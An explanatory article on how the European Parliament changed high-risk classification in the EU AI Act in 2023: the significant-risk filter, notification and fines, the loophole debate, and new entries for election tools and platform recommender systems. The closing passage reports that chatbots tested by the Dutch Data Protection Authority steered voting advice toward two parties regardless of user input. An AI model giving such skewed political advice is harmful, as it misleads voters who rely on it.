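# The European Parliament's changes to high-risk classification in the EU AI Act

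## How the AI Act defines high-risk systems and what Parliament voted in June 2023

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The final text needed the agreement of the European Parliament, whose directly elected members are called MEPs, and the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states meet. Parliament and the Council each adopt a position, and their negotiators then settle the final wording with the Commission in meetings called trilogues. The Act became law in 2024. The EU has changed it since, and in June 2026 approved delays to some of its obligations, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026).

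The Act ranks AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few practices outright, such as some forms of social scoring. The next level is high-risk systems, which providers may put on the market only if they meet strict requirements. Some other systems face lighter duties, mainly about transparency, and the rest face no new obligations, according to the European Parliament's outline of the proposal.

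Most of the Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems, so the rule for classifying them matters to anyone who builds, for example, a recruitment tool. On 14 June 2023, Parliament voted to change that rule so that a system on the Act's list of sensitive uses would count as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. It also voted to expand the list, notably by adding election systems and the recommender systems of very large social media platforms.

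### What high-risk status means and how a system acquires it

The main duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. These duties apply only if the system is high-risk. The provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. The system needs clear instructions, adequate accuracy and security, and a design that lets people oversee and stop it. For remote biometric identification, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Legal Affairs Committee, in an opinion of the European Parliament (2022), wanted both of them to have the necessary competence, training and authority. Before the system reaches the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment,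 the procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements.

Article 6(1) classifies some AI systems as high-risk based on EU product law. The system must be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by legislation listed in an annex to the Act, such as the legislation on medical devices. That legislation must also require a third party to assess the product before sale. *Guidance on Classification and Conformity Assessments for High-Risk AI Systems* points out that an in-house check by the manufacturer does not count. Parliament's only change to these conditions was to specify that the third-party assessment must concern risks to health and safety.

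The dispute was over Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The Commission's proposal grouped these uses into eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider states for it. For example, software that ranks texts falls under Annex III if the provider sells it to rank job applications, but not if the provider sells it to rank customer complaints.

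### The Commission's rule and the Council's exception

Under Article 6(2) of the Commission's proposal, every system referred to in Annex III was high-risk. The Commission had assessed the risk when it drew up the annex, so nobody had to assess individual systems. It could later add uses within the annex's eight areas if they were at least as risky as those already there. A provider could tell whether its system was high-risk by reading the annex. But the rule was blunt, and a tool that filed job applications into folders could face the same requirements as one that decided which applicants to reject.

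The Council softened this in its general approach, the negotiating position it adopted unanimously on 6 December 2022. The wording appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that sets the institutions' texts side by side for the trilogues. Annex III systems would remain high-risk unless their output was "purely accessory" to the relevant action or decision and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, the Council described "purely accessory" output as having only negligible or minor relevance to what a human does or decides, and gave translation for informative purposes and document management as examples. Profiling, the automated evaluation of a person from personal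 data, would not typically qualify. The Commission was to specify the details in binding implementing acts within a year of the law's entry into force.

So the Council's exception depended on how much the output contributed to a decision. Parliament chose a different question.

### How the filter entered Parliament's text

Two committees led the work in Parliament, one for the internal market and consumer protection and one for civil liberties. Each had a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts a committee's position and negotiates over it: Brando Benifei of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats, and Dragoș Tudorache of the liberal group Renew Europe. Their joint draft report of April 2022 had no filter. The amendments in the copy of the draft skip from Article 5 to Article 7, leaving Article 6 as the Commission wrote it. The lack of a filter doesn't show that they both opposed one, because the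 draft included only the points on which they could easily agree, according to its explanatory part (European Parliament, 2022).

Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'*, an account of the committees' debate on the draft on 11 May 2022, does not mention the filter either, though Axel Voss of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) called in that debate for weighing pros and cons so as not to hinder AI development. Voss then steered the Legal Affairs Committee's opinion of September 2022, which also contained no amendment to Article 6.

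Euractiv, a news outlet that covers EU policy, reported that the MEPs working on the Act would discuss the classification process at a political meeting on 1 February 2023. By March the working text included the filter. Inside Privacy's *A Preview into the European Parliament's Position on the EU's AI Act* (2023) describes compromise drafts in which Annex III systems count as high-risk only if they pose a significant risk of harm. The political groups reached a provisional deal on the whole Act on 27 April.

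The two committees approved the text on 11 May 2023. The full Parliament approved it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The first trilogue began the same day.

The groups that asked for the filter are harder to identify. Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* names no sponsor for it, though it reports that the Greens requested the environmental test for critical infrastructure and that centre-left lawmakers obtained the entry on platform recommender systems. The vote counts don't show who wanted the filter either, because the deal bound every group to support the compromise without tabling alternatives, with a partial exception for the EPP on biometric identification.

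In IAPP's *A look at European Parliament's AI Act negotiations*, Tudorache described a split over how to measure risk, with the left calling for fundamental rights impact assessments and the right interested in listing the benefits of an AI system. Together with Voss's warning, this suggests that the centre-right was the most likely to favour a rule that takes systems out of the strict regime, though this is an inference from general attitudes. The Council's exception, adopted two months before the February meeting, may also have been a major influence.

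### The significant-risk test

Parliament's filter consists of Amendments 234 to 237 to Article 6, as published in the EU's Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024). Amendment 234 replaced the Commission's single sentence with a rule that a system within the areas and uses of Annex III would count as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

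Parliament's test and the Council's could classify the same system differently. If a program's ranking of applicants determines who gets an interview, its output is clearly not accessory, so the provider cannot use the Council's exception. Under Parliament's test, the provider could still argue that the likely harm is too small or too improbable to be significant.

Everything then depends on the word "significant". Parliament defined "risk" in Article 3 as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A "significant risk" is one that is significant because of the combination of these elements:

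- its severity;
- its intensity;
- its probability of occurrence;
- the duration of its effects;
- its ability to affect an individual, a plurality of persons or a particular group.

Under Recital 32, the assessor should consider a risk's severity, intensity, probability and duration together, and consider separately whom it can affect. A severe harm that is unlikely to affect a person could qualify as a significant risk, and so could a mild harm that is likely to affect a group over a long period.

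The definition is circular, since it defines a significant risk as a risk that is significant. It contains no threshold and no weights for its elements. It lists severity and intensity separately without distinguishing them. The last element rules out almost nothing, because any harm to people affects an individual, several people or a group.

The definition does not settle whether a provider should assess the risk to each person or to everyone affected. If a screening tool wrongly rejects one applicant in a thousand and half a million people apply through it, the probability is low for each applicant, but 500 people lose a chance at a job. It is also unclear whether a provider should assess the system before or after accounting for its own safeguards, which could decide the result for many products.

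### The environmental test and the promised guidelines

Amendment 234 has a separate sentence for point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. A system under that point would be high-risk if it posed a significant risk of harm to the environment. Environmental harm is most naturally read as an extra ground, so a control system for a water plant could be high-risk even if it endangered no one's health.

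The recitals make this less clear. Recital 32 refers to harm to health and safety or fundamental rights "and", for safety components of critical infrastructure, to the environment. Someone could read the "and" as requiring both kinds of harm. Recital 32a, on the procedure for providers, mentions the environment for Annex III systems in general, not just for infrastructure. Recitals cannot override an article, but providers and authorities consult them when an article is vague.

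Parliament left much of the remaining detail to Commission guidelines, which were to specify when the output of Annex III systems would and would not pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This instruction did not mention the environment. The Commission had to deliver the guidelines six months before the regulation entered into force, when the regulation could not yet bind it. It also had to consult the AI Office first, which Parliament's version of the regulation was supposed to create. Providers would have had good reason to want the guidelines early, but the text did not guarantee that they would get them.

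### Notifying the authority

Under Amendment 235, a provider that thought its listed system posed no significant risk had to notify the national supervisory authority, the body that each member state puts in charge of applying the Act, and explain why the high-risk requirements did not apply. If the provider meant the system for use in two or more member states, it had to notify the AI Office instead.

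Recital 32a envisaged a one-page summary, on a standard Commission template, describing the system, its intended purpose and why it would pose no significant risk. The provider was expected to file it before marketing the system, ideally during development, and could then go to market without waiting for an answer.

The authority had three months to object if it considered the system misclassified. It had to give reasons, and the provider could appeal with further arguments. An authority that agreed with the provider did not have to reply, so silence counted as no objection. This kept the work small for everyone, but a provider that heard nothing could not tell whether the authority had reviewed its file and agreed or had never read it.

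Even if the three-month review ended without an objection, authorities could still intervene later under Article 65, the procedure for AI systems that present a risk at national level. The review ran "without prejudice to" that article, and Recital 32a confirmed that authorities could still act under it, as with any other AI system on the market. It is less certain what they could do about a misclassified system that had caused no visible trouble. For cross-border systems, the notification went to the AI Office but the review remained with "the national supervisory authority", and Amendment 235 did not specify which country's authority that was.

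### Fines and yearly reports

Amendment 236 made providers liable to fines under Article 71, the Act's general article on penalties, if they misclassified a system as exempt and placed it on the market before the deadline for objection. A provider could launch the day after notifying, but the amendment made no exception for honest mistakes.

If a provider waited out the three months before launching and the authority missed the error, this fine did not apply, however wrong the classification was. Other penalties might have applied, on the argument that the system had been high-risk all along and had not met the ordinary requirements, but Parliament did not address this. It is also unclear what "before the deadline" would mean for a provider that never notified the authority, since the objection period would presumably never have started.

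Amendment 237 required each national authority to report every year to the AI Office on the number of notifications, the high-risk areas they concerned and the decisions taken. It did not require anyone to publish the reports. Parliament required only high-risk systems to be registered in the EU's public database, so a job applicant could not have used it to check whether the software that sorted the applications had avoided high-risk classification through the filter.

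## Is the filter a proportionate test or a loophole?

Supporters of the filter objected that the Commission's list was too blunt. The high-risk duties are expensive, and they exist to protect people from harm. On this view, a provider whose product endangers nobody should not have to meet them just because it sells to recruiters.

The employers' group Polish Confederation Lewiatan endorsed Parliament's version of Article 6 in *EU AI Act* (2023), its recommendations for the trilogues. It described the filter as a reminder that only uses with a significant risk of harm belong in the high-risk category. It also liked the notification procedure, because providers could use it to justify their position to an authority. But it did not think the filter was enough for employment systems, and also wanted the Council's Annex III entry for them, which it considered narrower and closer to the actual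 risk.

After the committee vote in May 2023, Benifei, one of the rapporteurs, defended the whole text as balancing fundamental rights with legal certainty for businesses and support for innovation, according to Computer Weekly's *MEPs vote in raft of amendments to EU AI Act*. His point about innovation supports the filter better than his point about legal certainty does, because the Commission's rule only required a provider to check whether its product was on a list, while the filter also required it to judge whether a risk was "significant".

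The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe), whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, also objected after the same vote. It said MEPs had extended the bans and the high-risk uses too far and had abandoned the Act's risk-based structure.

### How many systems would be high-risk

The Commission estimated in its 2021 impact assessment that 5% to 15% of all AI applications would be high-risk. Industry groups argued that the real share was much higher. Their figures come mostly from appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes business use of AI, and from similar bodies elsewhere. These organisations know the companies well, but they speak for the firms that would have to pay for compliance.

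The highest figure is in Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), which appliedAI and several national AI associations helped to produce. They asked 113 startups in six countries which risk class their main product would fall into, and between 33% and 50% of the products came out as high-risk. However, the startups classified their own products, and only 65% had familiarised themselves with the Act before the survey, so many of the others were presumably guessing.

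For appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), the initiative itself classified 106 examples of AI in ordinary business functions from a public library. It used the drafts then available, which did not yet include Parliament's filter. It found that 19 were high-risk (18%), 44 low-risk, 42 unclear and one possibly prohibited. If all the unclear cases were high-risk, the share would rise to 58%. But based on its discussions with the EU institutions, appliedAI said most of them could be low-risk. That would leave the high-risk share not far above the Commission's range.

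*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 paper from appliedAI Institute for Europe, gives a newer figure based on the final Act. It collected 2,451 use cases from the public descriptions of 628 German AI startups and classified them with the help of a language model, followed by legal review. Of the 559 startups it could classify, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk. It assigned each startup the class of its riskiest use, so a company with one high-risk product and nine harmless ones counted as high-risk. The Commission had estimated the share of applications, which would be lower than the share of companies if many companies have several products.

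None of these studies measured over-inclusion, the share of listed systems that pose no significant risk. In appliedAI's sample, nine of the ten human resources tools were classified as high-risk. This could mean that the list is too broad, or that most software used in hiring and managing people can harm them. Someone would have to examine the nine tools to find out.

The unclear cases support the filter only in part. Many arose because it was unclear what the drafts meant by allocating a "task" to a worker, or by a "safety component". The filter would not have clarified those terms, but it could have helped a provider who was sure that the risk was low to notify the authority without first settling whether the tool was on the list. A provider who was also unsure about the risk would have had two vague terms to interpret instead of one.

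The costs of compliance are easier to document, and they are wasted if a tool is harmless. A study for the Commission's impact assessment, which the appliedAI Institute for Europe cites, estimated that a company of 50 people with one product would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. Half of the 63 startups that gave an estimate in the 2022 survey expected to pay between €160,000 and €330,000. The 15 venture capital firms in the survey considered startups with high-risk systems less attractive to invest in.

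### The case against

Critics attacked the filter as soon as the committees had voted. Their main objection was that providers would have a financial interest in whether their systems counted as high-risk. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, told Computer Weekly that providers would be "hugely incentivised" to use the Council's exception for "purely accessory" output. He doubted that anyone sold a system that performed a task listed in Annex III and was still purely accessory to the outcome. The Council's examples do little to resolve this doubt, since many translation and document management tools would probably not fall under Annex III anyway. Leufer called Parliament's version "something much worse", because providers could assess for themselves whether their systems posed a significant risk.

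The most detailed academic criticism from this period is by Haataja and Bryson (2023), in *The European Parliament's AI Regulation*. Meeri Haataja runs Saidot, an AI governance company, and Joanna Bryson is a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin. They gave three reasons for calling the procedure "extremely problematic":

- It cast doubt on the lawmakers' ability to draw up credible high-risk categories, although the list presumably rested on plenty of evidence of harm.
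- It gave providers who would rather not comply "considerable wiggle room" in interpreting the risk.
- Authorities would need many more staff to assess the notifications.

They feared that authorities would use the Act only in extreme cases, imposing heavy burdens on a few selected companies after the harm was done.

In the same article, Haataja and Bryson also criticised Parliament for adding duties on accessibility and environmental reporting, since heavier duties give companies more reason to avoid the "high-risk" label. They recommended a narrow but definite list, which would also deal with over-inclusion but would let lawmakers, not providers, decide which uses were harmless.

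The campaign against the filter peaked on 7 September 2023, when 118 organisations published a joint statement. BEUC's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023) names the three at its head as BEUC itself, which represents European consumer groups, the digital rights network EDRi and Access Now. The full text, available as Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, lists all the signatories. They objected that a company subject to the law could decide "unilaterally" whether the law applied to it, and they predicted four consequences:

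- Nobody would know for certain which systems were high-risk.
- Member states would interpret the term differently, which would fragment the single market.
- Authorities would lack the resources to monitor the self-assessments.
- Unscrupulous developers would avoid the basic requirements and gain an advantage over responsible ones.

The signatories wanted the Commission's original Article 6 back. They blamed the filter on lobbying by "Big Tech and other industry players", but offered no evidence in their statement. The Polish employers' endorsement shows that some businesses welcomed Parliament's filter, but doesn't show that they wrote it.

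The prediction of fragmentation is plausible. Under Parliament's text, a provider selling in one country would notify that country's authority, and 27 authorities could each interpret "significant risk" differently. The Commission's guidelines were supposed to reduce these differences. The Council's exception was less exposed to this problem because the Commission would have specified the details in binding acts.

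The first prediction needs a qualification because the Commission's list did not fully provide the "objective, coherent and legally certain" process the signatories wanted. Even without Parliament's filter, appliedAI could not classify 40% of its examples. Restoring the old text would have removed the uncertainty about "significant" but still left it unclear what the list covered.

### Would developers "decide themselves"?

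According to the joint statement, developers would "decide themselves" whether their systems were high-risk. This was true of the Council's text. A provider that considered its system's output purely accessory did not have to notify anyone, so an authority would normally have learned of a mistake only after the system was on the market.

The claim that providers could decide unilaterally was only partly true of Parliament's text, because they had to notify an authority, which could object and overturn their decision. The signatories described this procedure correctly in a footnote but did not qualify the claim in the main text.

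Still, the provider's decision took effect at once and stood unless the authority acted. In *The European Artificial Intelligence Act*, a paper from Humboldt University in Berlin, Kalojan Hoffmeister (2023) thought that notification would ease the worry about abuse but pointed out that a provider could launch during the three months. Hoffmeister also warned that if authorities had to answer every notification, the backlog would keep them from finding the dangerous systems. Under the adopted text, authorities didn't have to answer when they agreed with the provider, but they still had to review every notification, so much of the burden would have remained.

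The Commission's text also relied on providers to classify their own systems. A provider stated its system's intended purpose and compared it with Annex III, and no authority had to confirm the result. Parliament's filter requires the provider to use more judgement. An inspector can usually tell from a product's instructions and advertising whether it is meant to rank job applicants. But to show that the ranking poses a significant risk, the inspector has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and the provider can respond with its own estimate.

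Leufer thought Parliament's filter was worse than the Council's exception, even though only Parliament required notification. This may be because Parliament's test was much wider and could exempt even a system whose output settled the decision.

### The Legal Service's paper and the negotiators' reply

By the autumn of 2023, the negotiators had moved on to a compromise. A note by the Council of the EU (2023) for the trilogue of 2 and 3 October proposed that Annex III systems should be high-risk by default unless they "exceptionally" posed no significant risk. Parliament's text had treated listed systems as high-risk only if they posed a significant risk, whereas under the compromise the provider needed a reason to take a system out of the category.

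On 13 October, Parliament's Legal Service produced a paper on Article 6, Article 7 (which covers changes to the high-risk list) and Annex III. The press called it a legal opinion. Schmalenberger requested the document under the EU's rules on public access and describes the reply in *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'* (2023). Parliament said that the Legal Service had not drawn up a formal opinion and that it had found only an informal "non-paper", which it published in its register under the reference EP-PE_AVS(2023)3467.

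A Euractiv report, excerpted in apDC's *AI Act* (2023), described the paper as negative and contrary to the filter-based approach. Negotiators were discussing a series of exemption conditions at the time, so the criticism probably concerned those conditions rather than Parliament's June text, which had a notification procedure. The paper was also informal, so it carried less weight than a formal opinion. But it meant campaigners and academics were no longer the only ones with doubts about the filter.

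The leading MEPs kept the filter and revised its conditions. According to Digital Watch's *MEPs forge ahead with high-risk AI classification despite legal concerns*, the new version exempted systems that had minimal influence on a decision, augmented human work, identified patterns in decisions or did preparatory tasks. Systems that profiled people would always be high-risk. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products already on the market, could reassess a system and fine the provider for misclassifying it. The Commission could adjust the conditions in some circumstances.

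The revision answered some of the criticism. It is easier to check whether a tool only prepares files for a human than whether its risk is significant, although "minimal influence" is still a matter of degree. The rule on profiling removed providers' discretion over a group of systems that worried the critics. But providers would still classify their own systems first, so the revision did not meet the main demand of the 118 organisations.

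The internet companies' association DOT Europe criticised the rule on profiling in its *Open Letter AI Act Trilogues* (23 October 2023), arguing that it would undermine the flexibility to fit the law to the risk of each use. DOT Europe wanted profiling to count as high-risk only if it had significant legal effects on the individual. It called the rule a "significant loophole to the exemption", while campaigners used "loophole" for the opposite complaint.

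The institutions nevertheless agreed on wording for Article 6 that month, as Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) reported. Criticism continued in 2024, when an article in Verfassungsblog, a site for debate on constitutional law, called the exceptions in the final version "somewhat disappointing" because they could let dangerous systems escape regulation.

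### What the disagreement turns on

Supporters of the filter trusted providers to classify their own systems first if an authority could correct them, while the signatories wanted lawmakers to settle classification in the list. Another option was to require providers to get approval before using an exemption. This would have removed much of the advantage of a self-serving classification, but it would also have delayed harmless products, and authorities would have needed enough staff to decide every application before launch. Hoffmeister rejected compulsory third-party assessment of high-risk systems for a similar reason, expecting a huge backlog that would hold back innovation.

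They also disagreed about whether the test was objective enough to enforce, and much depends on how well evidence supports the list. Haataja and Bryson assumed that evidence of harm supported it. After the Act became law, CCIA promoted a study by the legal scholar Martin Ebers, which concluded that empirical evidence did not adequately support the high-risk classification. If Ebers is right, some way out of the list is necessary, but that does not make Parliament's test a good one. To overrule a provider, an authority would have had to show that a risk was significant under a definition with no threshold, and a provider with good lawyers could have disputed every step.

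Finally, the two sides expected providers to behave differently. appliedAI assumed that companies in doubt would treat a system as high-risk to be safe, and so would comply or drop the product more often than necessary. Leufer expected companies to opt out of the high-risk category whenever they could. appliedAI could be right about, for example, a bank with a large compliance department, and Leufer about a startup short of money. Nobody could observe either behavior in 2023 because the rules did not yet apply.

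The cost of classifying too many systems as high-risk also depends on how much of the required work a careful company would do anyway. Conor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, told Computer Weekly that good data, documentation and human oversight should already be standard practice. If so, the Act adds little to a responsible provider's costs. But the startups in the 2022 survey rated data governance and risk management as the hardest requirements to meet.

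If compliance costs €250,000 per system and the filter exempts ten harmless systems for every harmful one, it saves €2.5 million for each harmful system it exempts. The ten-to-one ratio is a guess, but on these rough figures the filter is worth having only if the requirements would have prevented less than €2.5 million of harm from that system. That seems likely for a program that sorts a few hundred job applications a year, but not for one that helps decide who receives welfare benefits across a whole country.

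## Adding election systems and platform recommender systems to Annex III

The filter let providers take listed systems out of the high-risk category, but in the same vote Parliament made the list longer. Amendments 710 to 740 changed entries in all eight areas of Annex III. The last two amendments added AI meant to influence voters and AI that selects posts on the largest social media platforms, neither of which the Commission had proposed.

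Parliament added both kinds of system to the eighth area of Annex III, on the administration of justice and democratic processes. The Commission's only entry there covered software that helps judges research and apply the law.

### What the two entries covered

Amendment 739 covered AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. A party's chatbot for persuading undecided voters would be covered even if it had no chance of changing the result.

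The amendment exempted systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for organising a campaign's administration and logistics. Software that plans routes for canvassers is clearly exempt. It is harder to classify a program that scores voters by how persuadable they are so that staff can write advertisements for the highest scorers. Voters see the advertisement but never the score, which suggests that the program is exempt. But scoring voters is not administration or logistics, and it may affect the election result more than the wording of the advertisement does.

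Recital 40a justified the entry as a way to address the risks of undue external interference with the right to vote and disproportionate effects on democracy and the rule of law.

Amendment 740 covered recommender systems, the software that selects or ranks content for users, on social media platforms. It applied only to platforms designated as very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services. A platform can be designated once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU, and designated platforms must assess and reduce the risks they create for society. The amendment covered only recommendations of user-generated content, not the selection of advertisements.

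The Commission had designated the first 17 very large platforms in April 2023, seven weeks before the vote. Among them, Facebook and TikTok are obviously social media, while Zalando and Booking.com are not. YouTube and Wikipedia are less clear, and the DSA does not define "social media platform".

In recital 40b, the European Parliament justified the entry on recommender systems by citing the number of people who use these platforms and the platforms' influence on public opinion, elections and online safety. It expected the AI Act's technical requirements to help platforms meet their DSA duties, and it wanted the DSA's authorities to enforce the entry.

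### How the filter would have applied

Amendment 709 rewrote the opening sentence of Annex III to make every entry subject to the criteria in Article 6. A provider of an election system or a recommender system could therefore have argued that its product posed no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

That test, which providers used to decide whether their systems were high-risk, did not include risks to democracy, although Parliament included them elsewhere. Amendment 238 allowed the Commission to add uses to Annex III because they endangered democracy and the rule of law, and Amendment 263 required providers of high-risk systems to assess risks to democracy.

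An authority could have answered that manipulating voters violates a fundamental right. Recital 40a cites Article 39 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but that article protects the right to vote only in elections to the European Parliament. For a national election or a referendum, the authority would have had to rely on another right, such as freedom of information or data protection.

The risk would also have been hard to measure, because Parliament had not settled whether to count it per person or in total. If a campaign tool reached five million voters and changed the vote of one in 500, the effect on the average voter would be tiny, but the 10,000 changed votes could decide a close election. A provider would have had an incentive to emphasize the effect per voter.

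Recommender systems raise the same problem on a larger scale. A platform could have pointed out that no single recommendation does much harm, and an authority could have replied that the system makes billions of them. Because the platforms operate across the EU, they would have sent their notifications to the AI Office.

### Parliament's other changes to the list

Most of Parliament's other additions reached the final Act in some form. The table compares the main ones with the Annex III that became law in 2024.

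| Area | Parliament's change in June 2023 | Final Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Added emotion recognition and other inferences about personal characteristics | Lists emotion recognition and categorisation by sensitive attributes |
| Infrastructure | Added critical digital infrastructure, rail and air traffic | Lists digital infrastructure, but not rail or air traffic |
| Education | Added exam monitoring and tools that assess a person's appropriate level of education | Lists both |
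| Credit scoring | Removed the exemption for small providers and exempted fraud detection | Same |
| Insurance | Added decisions on eligibility for health and life insurance | Lists risk assessment and pricing for both |
| Emergency services | Added classification of emergency calls and patient triage | Lists both |
| Policing | Removed predictions of individual offending, in order to ban them, and deepfake detection | Lists predictions not based solely on profiling; omits deepfake detection |
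| Migration | Added border surveillance and forecasts of migration | Lists systems that detect or identify people; omits forecasts |
| Justice | Added administrative bodies and alternative dispute resolution | Lists dispute resolution, but not administrative bodies |

The Council's position had exempted small companies from the entries on credit scoring and insurance. In September 2023, its presidency proposed dropping both exemptions because the harm to people's rights would not depend on a company's size, according to a Council note.

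### The arguments over election systems

The best argument for the election entry is that outsiders can hardly check personalised persuasion. Anyone can see a campaign poster and object to it, but if a chatbot gives each voter a different message, rivals and journalists may never see those messages. High-risk status requires logs and technical documentation, which an authority could inspect after a complaint.

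The election entry does little against external interference, the risk that recital 40a lists first. A foreign intelligence service running fake accounts will not complete a conformity assessment, and it can use general-purpose tools that are not marketed for influencing elections. The compliance costs would fall mainly on parties and suppliers that openly state what their products are for.

The wording is also broad. Campaigns exist to persuade voters, so even a candidate's chatbot that accurately answers questions about the manifesto is arguably intended to influence voting behaviour. Parliament's filter might have exempted a harmless tool of this kind from high-risk classification. Parliament dealt with the most harmful tools separately, by voting to ban AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. The election entry was for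 the systems in between, which could be sold if they met the high-risk requirements.

On balance the entry seems justified, though more as a way of keeping records of open campaigning than as a defence against foreign interference.

### The arguments over recommender systems

Supporters of the recommender entry could point out that the AI Act and the DSA regulate different things. The DSA requires a platform to assess and reduce the risks of its whole service, including risks to elections. The AI Act would have set requirements for the recommender system itself, on matters such as training data quality and human oversight. A platform might find through its DSA assessment that its feed spreads election falsehoods, and records kept under the AI Act might help explain why.

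The main objection to adding recommender systems was that it would duplicate the DSA, which already required the largest platforms to assess these systems, submit to independent audits and offer at least one feed not based on profiling. These duties first applied in late August 2023, so when Parliament voted, nobody could know whether they were insufficient. Recital 40b said the two laws should complement each other, but a platform would still have had to document the same system under both.

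CCIA Europe complained that MEPs had extended the high-risk uses too far. The complaint was about the whole list, but the industry group's members included Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, so they had a direct interest in this entry. That interest does not make the complaint wrong, and some of the high-risk requirements fit recommender systems badly. For example, a feed can be harmful because it predicts very accurately what will keep a teenager watching, so a rule on accuracy would not address the main worry.

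### What the negotiators did with them

The Council of the European Union had no counterpart to either entry, but it quickly accepted the one on election systems. In its note of 25 September 2023, it marked that entry green, meaning that negotiators had provisionally agreed at technical level on Parliament's exact wording.

The next row, on recommender systems, was red, and the column for the agreed text was empty. According to the note, red rows in Annex III would wait for agreement on the related topics of the bans and law enforcement. That makes sense for the red entries on policing and migration, but recommender systems have no obvious connection with either topic.

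Negotiators did not agree on the list of high-risk uses at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October. By 24 November, the Council of the European Union had listed twelve topics for the decisive meeting in December, and recommender systems were not among them. Negotiators had probably dropped the entry by then, though they may not have done so formally until later. According to another Council note, Parliament adopted the agreed text of the whole Act in March 2024, replacing its amendments of June 2023.

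The election entry is now point 8(b) of Annex III. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of organisations that support democracy, quotes the entry, and its wording is almost the same as the text Parliament adopted in 2023. The final Act has no entry for recommender systems.

The negotiators rejected the recommender entry, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU’s AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions* (2024). He attributes the proposal to Green lawmakers, but Euractiv had credited the centre-left with obtaining it. Both could be true if the Greens proposed it and the centre-left got it into the compromise.

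The summaries of open issues in the Council's September and November notes do not explain the rejection, so the reasons given here are inferences. The most likely is overlap with the DSA, since Parliament itself had needed a long recital to explain how the two laws would fit together. The additions were also easy for Parliament to concede while it was fighting over facial recognition and general-purpose AI.

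Recommender systems could still come under the Act through the vague provisions on access to self-employment in Annex III's area on work, as Bertuzzi pointed out. Someone who earns a living from videos depends on the platform's ranking to reach viewers, so the ranking arguably controls access to self-employment. The argument looks weak for an ordinary feed, because the entries in that area concern recruitment and decisions within working relationships, and a platform can say that its feed is intended to show users what they want to watch.

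### Platforms under the DSA and the AI Office

Since 2023, the Commission has used the DSA against recommender systems without needing the AI Act. In December 2024, it opened proceedings against TikTok over election risks, including those from its recommender system, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election. In January 2026, it extended an investigation of X's recommender system to cover the platform's switch to a system based on Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. The next month, it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommendations, broke the DSA.

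These cases show that the Commission could act on recommender systems years before a high-risk entry would have had any effect, although opening an investigation doesn't make a feed safer and a preliminary finding is not a final decision. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act so that the duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027. Dropping the entry has so far done little to weaken enforcement. The loss may be greater later, because no platform will have to produce the AI Act's technical documentation for its feed.

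The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces parts of the Act, exclusive competence over AI systems that constitute or are integrated into a very large platform or search engine. The Office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, these powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

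This lets the AI Office supervise recommender systems, but it does not make them high-risk. Few of the Act's rules therefore cover an ordinary feed. The Office can enforce the Act's bans, for instance on manipulative techniques, and any transparency duties that apply, but it cannot demand the risk management or human oversight that Amendment 740 would have required.

Parliament's recital treated compliance with the AI Act as helping platforms to meet the DSA. Under the Omnibus, the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits are instead the "first point of entry" for assessing AI on a very large platform. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards, but authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so they might have to ask for the same documents twice.

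### Do chatbots that give voting advice fall under point 8(b)?

When Parliament adopted the election entry, a typical system covered by it would have been a tool built for campaigns. By 2025, voters were asking general chatbots whom to vote for. The Dutch Data Protection Authority tested four chatbots before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025 and compared them with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established Dutch tools that match users with parties.

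The chatbots often recommended either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, whatever the user asked, according to The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025). One of these two ranked first in more than 56% of cases, according to the authority's statement, which Privacy-Web republished as *AP waarschuwt chatbots geven vertekend stemadvies*.

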